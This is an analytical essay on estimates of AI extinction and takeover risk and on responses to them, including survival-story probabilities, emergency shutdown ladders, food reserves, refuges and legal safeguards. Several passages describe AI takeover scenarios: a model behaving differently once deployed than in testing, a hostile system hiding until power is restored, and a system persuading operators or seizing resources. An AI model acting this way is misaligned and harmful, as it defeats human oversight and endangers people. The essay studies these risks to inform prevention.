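Several people who have worked at the leading companies have recently given figures for extinction alone. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). SMARTmania reports two more figures from interviews published by the non-profit Palisade Research: Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 per cent, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about half. These figures are much higher than the tournament's, even though Hubinger's covers only ten years. The interviewers admit that their sample is unrepresentative because they used their own contacts and spoke to many members of safety teams.

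### Counting the ways to survive

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from the other end in *AI Survival Stories*. They list the ways humanity might escape destruction by AI and ask how far each can be trusted:

1. Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful AI appears, but its goals don't lead it to destroy people.
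4. Some powerful systems do have dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of doom is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. To get it below 1 per cent if all four are equally reliable, each must have more than a 68 per cent chance of working. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that an optimist who wants to rule out any significant risk would have to be unreasonably confident in these stories. Each has its own difficulty. A ban, for instance, needs the whole world to agree, although every country would gain by continuing to develop AI.

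The failures may also be connected. Suppose the world is equally likely to be cooperative or locked in a race, and each layer works 90 per cent of the time in the cooperative world but only 10 per cent in the racing one. Before we know which world we are in, each layer still has a 50 per cent chance of working. But in the racing world all four fail with a probability of 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, so the overall chance of doom is about 33 per cent, more than five times the earlier result. People who multiply four separate guesses may therefore badly underestimate the risk.

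The method gives a total probability without dividing it among outcomes. Hawthorne and his co-authors define doom as extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so severe that people can't make meaningful choices. Their definition excludes a future in which AI has political control but people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. The comfortable form of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe might therefore count as survival under this definition but as a disaster in the AI Impacts survey.

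Dividing a total into separate outcomes requires a further estimate. If the four layers left a 10 per cent chance of takeover, Greenblatt's conditional figure would make extinction 2.5 per cent likely, and Levin's would make extinction or near-extinction about 8 per cent likely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also breaks the total into four components, using numbers it describes as rough guesses based loosely on what experts have said.

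### Evidence that would narrow the disagreement

Greenblatt and his critics disagree about how likely a victorious AI system would be to care slightly about people. Researchers can't test a victorious system, but they could test whether today's systems keep small, easy promises to people while pursuing a larger goal without supervision. Consistent failure would count against Greenblatt's estimate of 85 per cent. Success would be weaker evidence in his favour, because today's systems depend on people and so have other reasons to treat them well.

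RAND's fourth condition, that AI can keep running without people, is easier to observe. As long as AI needs people to mine ore, repair power lines and make chips, a system that killed most of them would soon stop working. Faster progress in robotics and automated factories would weaken that protection and make extinction more plausible. Studies of how isolated communities would manage without trade would show how hard it would be to kill the last survivors. Studies of how hospitals and power grids fail under pressure would test Levin's claim that defences collapse all at once.

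Surveys could easily ask better questions. The same respondents could estimate the chance of an AI takeover, divide it among ranges of deaths, from under 1 per cent of humanity to everyone, and say separately whether the survivors could regain control. A question about failed takeovers and misuse would cover catastrophes without an AI takeover. The Forecasting Research Institute has moved partly in this direction. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes asking a panel that the institute surveys repeatedly about an AI catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of people and, separately, about a smaller AI disaster. Events will eventually show who was right about the smaller disasters, which is some guide to whom to believe about the larger ones.

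Some of the disagreement may have little to do with evidence of this kind. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites Field (2025), who found that experts' estimates depend partly on how familiar they are with the main arguments about AI safety. He also found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, discussion should bring the camps together. But participants in the 2022 tournament had months to persuade one another, and at the end the specialists still put the chance of an AI catastrophe between five and six times as high as the superforecasters did.

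## Whether the distinctions change what should be done

Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated the death toll of an AI takeover for Redwood Research, thinks people should probably act in much the same way whether they expect a takeover to kill 25 per cent of people or 90 per cent, and whether they put its chance of causing extinction at 10 per cent or 90 per cent. He doesn't argue for this at length, but he notes that any survivors would still have lost their power and that the future would probably be much worse. His reasoning is most likely that preventing a takeover avoids all of these outcomes, so people don't need to know which one would have happened.

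Suppose a takeover has a 10 per cent chance of happening and a research programme would lower that to 9 per cent. If a takeover kills a quarter of the world's eight billion people, the programme saves 20 million lives on average. If it kills 90 per cent, the programme saves 72 million. The second figure is 3.6 times the first, but estimates of how well the programme works could easily be wrong by a larger factor. And if a rival programme would lower the chance to 8 per cent, it is the better choice at either death toll.

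The disagreement matters more for measures that help only if somebody survives. If extinction follows 90 per cent of takeovers rather than 10 per cent, the share that leaves people alive falls from 90 per cent to 10 per cent, and food stored for the survivors is one-ninth as likely to feed anyone. Greenblatt mentions that some measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts without preventing a takeover in the long run. Kahn's third condition for grading catastrophes was that some measures affect one grade more than another.

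| Measure | Examples | Outcomes it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | A ban on more powerful systems, limits on what a system may do | All of them |
| Emergency response | Shutting down data centres, networks or power | Whatever a loss of control would otherwise lead to |
| Reserves and refuges | Stored food, isolated shelters | Survivable catastrophe, and sometimes extinction |
| Legal and economic safeguards | Decisions reserved for people, incomes that don't depend on a job | Disempowerment |

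### Prevention

The AI safety researcher David Krueger gives prevention absolute priority. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), he writes that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He expects AI to surpass human intelligence in roughly five years unless something changes, and he wants an international ban on developing more powerful systems. He thinks other measures may reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

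Krueger is right that stored food is useless if humanity goes extinct. But resilience would still matter in every future where humanity survives, and his argument justifies neglecting those futures only if extinction is very likely or matters far more than anything else.

There is little evidence that governments could prevent an AI catastrophe by law. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 American experts over three rounds in January and February 2025 about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. The experts expressed limited optimism overall, but these are opinions about measures that nobody has yet tried against a catastrophe.

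Narrower kinds of prevention are easier to start on. In their playbook, Stix and colleagues recommend controlling where people use an AI system, which tools it can reach and what it has permission to do with them. For example, a system that forecasts electricity demand may not need the ability to switch off a substation. Removing that ability reduces the risk of both brief and months-long blackouts, whether the cause is a bad goal or an ordinary bug. But Stix and colleagues think society is highly unlikely to avoid a serious threat forever, because even a system with the right goals could malfunction. So they also want emergency plans that are easy to put into effect.

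### Responding to a loss of control

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examines what governments and companies would need if human oversight of an autonomous system failed. It found that the people who would have to respond don't agree on which capabilities are dangerous or which warning signs are best. Tests before release may mislead responders because a model can behave differently once it is in use. Published company safety frameworks also set no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

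The Hugging Face break-in, a year after the RAND report, was a small example of this last problem, because early signs of trouble at OpenAI did not trigger a full response for weeks. Somani and colleagues recommend that companies write escalation procedures and practise them, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers.

A warning scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* could provide the missing thresholds. Level 2 includes isolated incidents, level 3 requires consistent patterns across several uses, and level 4 requires widespread incidents and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures don't work and there are few ways left to contain the system. A government that waited for level 5 would probably be too late, so it might decide in advance what to do at levels 3 and 4. The lower levels grade the evidence that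 control is weakening, which is more useful in an emergency than a scale based on deaths.

Some preparation has begun. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a US exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such exercises can show whether officials would reach a decision in time, but not whether their decision would stop a real system.

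Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts incidents by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". Only the first kind needs a response plan, since no plan could help once the second kind had happened. He then grades responses by how much infrastructure they disrupt. The mildest affect at most one data centre. The next grade includes cutting networks or closing whole groups of data centres, and the most drastic shuts down power and production on a huge scale.

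The right response also depends on whether a system is actively resisting. If several automated systems have accidentally set each other off, as trading programs can in a stock market crash, breaking the connection between them may be enough. Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers for such cases, like the rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast. Against a hostile system, he proposes a ladder of increasingly severe steps, an idea he takes from Kahn and other nuclear strategists. People would keep each step in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. If they restored the power and networks before removing the system, they would face the same threat again, and it might hide and wait for them to do so.

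The prospects of stopping a hostile AI that has already spread around the world are poor. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts that the United States might attempt alone. The first is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 explosions, buildings would shield much of the equipment, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. The second, shutting down the internet, would be extremely difficult because it has so many alternative routes. The third, releasing another AI to hunt the first or compete with it for computing power, is speculative, and people might lose control of the second AI too.

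Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, so preventing the situation is paramount. He left out local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which might stop a system that hadn't spread. Somani and colleagues similarly warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. The case for emergency response is therefore strongest early in a loss of control.

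### Food, refuges and the cost of a shutdown

A drastic shutdown could itself be a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher expects that a widespread loss of power would disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. He suggests using each grade of response only for incidents that threaten roughly as much damage as the response itself would cause.

To take invented numbers, suppose a worldwide power shutdown would kill 200 million people but would certainly stop a rogue system. If only the deaths of people now alive count, the shutdown is justified when the system would otherwise have more than a 2.5 per cent chance of killing all eight billion. If stored food and backup power reduced the deaths from the shutdown to 40 million, the threshold would fall to 0.5 per cent. So food reserves meant for a survivable catastrophe could also help prevent extinction, because they would justify a shutdown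 at a lower level of risk.

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they expected its harm to be manageable. He adds that a system planning a takeover might be deterred if it believed they would order one. Nobody has tested either idea. Leaders who were more willing to order a shutdown would also be more likely to order one on a false alarm, and each such mistake might kill millions of people needlessly. Kahn's shelters had a similar drawback, since they might have encouraged a government to take more risks.

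Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global disaster, but Gruetzemacher says that no state has acted on their findings. Food could matter a great deal, since famine causes most of the deaths in models of nuclear winter. Storing a year's grain for everyone would be a huge task. At 600 grams per person per day, eight billion people need about 1.75 billion tonnes, well over half the world's annual cereal harvest. A realistic reserve might last some months while people rationed food and found other ways to produce it.

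A refuge is far smaller, an isolated, well-stocked shelter meant to keep a few thousand people alive so that they can eventually rebuild the population. In Kahn's table, 5,000 extra survivors would make no visible difference to any row. But for someone who agrees with Parfit about the last 1 per cent, a refuge might be worth more than a reserve that saved 50 million people, if no one would have survived without the refuge. No refuge has been tested in an AI disaster, though, and the survivors would still have to rebuild a society.

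Reserves and refuges work best when the danger fades, as fallout and soot do. A system that had defeated humanity could seize the food stores and search for the refuges. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* points out that it would also not need to hurry. A refuge might still help after a failed takeover, or if the system did not try to find the people inside. Otherwise the refuge would only delay their deaths, unless someone used the extra time to regain control.

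Gruetzemacher also proposes measures designed to work against a hostile system. Robots could need regular authorization from human-controlled equipment, enforced in hardware so that software could not override it. Power stations could have physical shutdown controls, and two people might have to be present to restart them. If these defences worked, a loss of control that would have been irreversible might become extremely damaging but recoverable. That would meet Kahn's third condition directly, by changing the grade of the outcome as well as its probability. But Gruetzemacher admits that his examples need much more technical detail, and a capable system might persuade the people who operate these controls to help it.

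### Protecting people's influence

If people gradually hand over decisions to AI because it decides better than they do, they may not want to use an emergency switch. The relevant safeguards in that case are legal and economic. A law might reserve certain decisions, such as going to war or changing the constitution, for people. Governments might give citizens a share of AI companies' profits, so that they keep some economic power after losing their jobs. Hospitals and power companies might have to employ people who could run them without AI.

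The evidence for these safeguards is weaker than for any other measure here, because no society has yet replaced most of its workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and countries that kept people in charge would lose out to competitors, and that fixing the problem in one institution could move it to another. So a single law would probably not be enough.

Gruetzemacher includes a slow loss of control through growing dependence among the accidents that call for circuit breakers, but the remedy fits this case poorly. Stock exchanges can stop trading when prices fall by a set percentage, but people might lose their influence gradually over twenty years, with no single day on which an alarm should sound. Switching off the machines would also become harder each year as fewer people remembered how to do the work. Regular drills might be more useful. If a hospital had to run one ward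 without AI for a day each year, its managers would find out whether the staff still could, and a steady decline from year to year would give them some warning.

Laws and property rights can restrain companies and officials who fear the courts, but they wouldn't restrain an AI system that already held decisive power, so they have to work before a system gains it. They might also make a violent takeover less likely if they kept AI systems dependent on human workers.

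### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a government can afford only one of two equally expensive measures. Measure A cuts the probability of every bad outcome by a tenth. Measure B stores food and medicine, which halves the deaths in a survivable catastrophe but has no other effect. All the figures below are invented.

| Outcome | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Lives saved by A | Lives saved by B |
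|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2% | 8 billion | 160 million | 16 million | 0 |
| Disempowerment without deaths | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Survivable catastrophe | 10% | 800 million | 80 million | 8 million | 40 million |
| Total | | | 240 million | 24 million | 40 million |

If only people alive today count, B is better by 16 million lives. Now suppose that extinction is w times as bad as the eight billion deaths alone, because it also destroys the future. In millions of lives, A is then worth 16w + 8, and

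16w + 8 > 40 when w > 2

So A is better for anyone who thinks extinction is more than twice as bad as the deaths of the people it kills. Fairly modest concern for the future is enough to pass that threshold. In Thorstad's model with a 20 per cent risk of extinction every century, the expected number of future people is only about four times the present population. If future people count as much as living ones, w is 5. If each counts a quarter as much, w is 2 and the measures tie. With Sagan's ten million years and equal weight for everyone, w is about 100,000.

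Counting deaths leaves out disempowerment, which kills nobody but is more than twice as likely as extinction in this example. A lowers its probability from 5 to 4.5 per cent, but this adds nothing to the number of lives A saves. To include disempowerment, someone has to decide how many deaths would be equally bad. If the answer is more than 3.2 billion, A is better than B even when extinction counts only for its present deaths. A legal safeguard that halved the chance of disempowerment and did nothing else would save no lives in the table, but it would be better than B if disempowerment were worse than 1.6 billion deaths.

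The choice between A and B also depends on how the risk is divided between extinction and survivable catastrophe, and forecasters disagree about that division. If the combined probability stays at 12 per cent and extinction makes up a quarter of it, roughly as the specialists in the 2022 tournament thought, A saves about 31 million people and B saves 36 million. If extinction makes up 78 per cent of the same 12 per cent, as Levin's odds suggest for takeovers, A saves about 77 million and B only 11 million.

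Greenblatt's claim therefore holds for a choice between two ways of preventing takeover, but not always for dividing a budget between prevention and survival. He limits it to "typical worldviews", which matters because the split between the outcomes changes the decision mainly for people who give future generations little weight. For someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths of the people now alive, A is better on either forecast.

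### When one safeguard creates another danger

Some measures lower one risk and raise another. Putting all advanced AI under a single authority could reduce the risk of extinction, because fewer developers could make a fatal mistake and none would have to race a rival. Inspectors would also know where to look. But the people running the authority might use its AI systems to make opposition hopeless. They would keep their influence, so this wouldn't be an AI takeover, but everyone else might lose theirs permanently.

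Suppose, again with invented figures, that central control lowers the chance of extinction from 2 per cent to 1 per cent but adds 2 percentage points to the chance of permanent domination, which would cause no deaths. If only expected deaths count, central control is better, because it reduces them by 80 million. Someone who thinks permanent domination is as bad as extinction would consider it worse, because it removes one percentage point of risk and adds two. The two effects balance if domination is half as bad as extinction. People could agree on every probability here and still disagree about whether to set up the authority.

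Krueger's ban would raise this problem in a milder form. It would give no one a powerful new system to rule with, but inspectors would have to check that no country was secretly building one, and they might need considerable powers to do so. Emergency shutdowns would also raise the problem. Gruetzemacher notes that a country trying to stop a system that had spread abroad would need other countries' cooperation or would have to violate their sovereignty. He also thinks a recovery would be inadequate if it restored the infrastructure but concentrated power. Time limits on emergency powers could reduce this danger, as could dividing the shutdown and restart controls among several institutions.

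Better defences could reduce both risks. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that if people could stop a superintelligent system whenever it tried to do harm, they could also stop a government or company from using an obedient one to seize power. Where such defences work, this is a good reason to prefer them to central control, but they are difficult to build.

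### Whether safety measures make the eventual disaster worse

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025) suggests that prevention could increase the damage. Its example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be better not to give it to her, because the chalk would help her climb higher, and she would then die when she fell instead of breaking a few bones.

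The argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will certainly have a serious failure, meaning one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the results to be.
3. Safety measures let AI become more powerful before it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Together these premises imply that we shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues don't apply this reasoning to ordinary precautions such as sterilizing surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time. They present the argument as a puzzle and challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

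An invented example shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose AI passes through three increasingly powerful stages, and a failure kills 10,000 people at the first, 10 million at the second and all eight billion at the third. Suppose also that people give up developing AI after any failure they survive.

| | Without safety measures | With safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure at each of the first two stages | 50% | 10% |
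| Chance of reaching the third stage | 25% | 81% |
| Expected deaths if failure at the third stage is certain | 2 billion | 6.5 billion |
| Expected deaths if the earlier chances also apply at the third stage | 1 billion | 650 million |

If AI is bound to fail at the third stage, safety measures more than triple the expected deaths, because they prevent the smaller failure that would have stopped development. If the measures keep working at the third stage, they save 350 million lives. Even if AI were certain to fail there without safety measures, the measures would save lives on average if they kept the chance of that failure below about 31 per cent.

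Cappelen and colleagues call the hope that safety can keep up "Optimism" and give three reasons to doubt it. Every safeguard depends on people and equipment that sometimes fail. Near-perfect safety needs very fine control, while almost any misuse of great power does damage. And if AI also helps with safety, its ability to protect people may sometimes fall behind its ability to harm them, and a single lapse could be enough to cause a catastrophe. These are good reasons to expect some failure eventually, but they don't show that a catastrophic one will happen whatever people do.

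Other replies concern what happens after the first failure. If a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village, you should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. For the same reason, if an AI catastrophe is coming regardless, safety measures that save lives beforehand are worthwhile. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the catastrophe may not be inevitable, and that an early disaster might frighten people into preventing a later one. They add that AI that seems safe might attract more money and so bring the catastrophe forward. But if people carried on as before after the early disaster, refusing the safety measures would only have added its victims to the total.

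A third reply is to limit the harm once a failure has begun. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures for doing so, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI system is about to spread, unless the measures encourage faster AI development. They doubt that such measures could keep up with a very powerful system, because harm is much easier to cause than to undo. They are more hopeful about measures that both help prevent a failure and limit its harm. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did. Gruetzemacher's authorization system for robots might work like this, since people could stop renewing the authorization after something had gone wrong.

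Developers could also pause AI development, as the climber could stop climbing. In a discussion of *AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who had only skimmed the article objected that a pause is the main safety measure people propose. Another commenter thought the paper's criticism applied to his own methods for aligning AI. The third premise would not hold during a pause, because AI would not become more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument, so the argument is compatible with Krueger's position. It counts mainly against measures that make it easier to continue developing AI.

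The argument also depends on the difference between survivable catastrophe and extinction. Cappelen and colleagues concede in a footnote that once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher makes the fall no worse. They think AI may be different, because a powerful system could do something worse than kill everyone, such as enslave people forever. But if extinction is the worst outcome, and any failure would already cause it, a safety measure that postpones the failure by ten years gives eight billion people up to ten more years of life.
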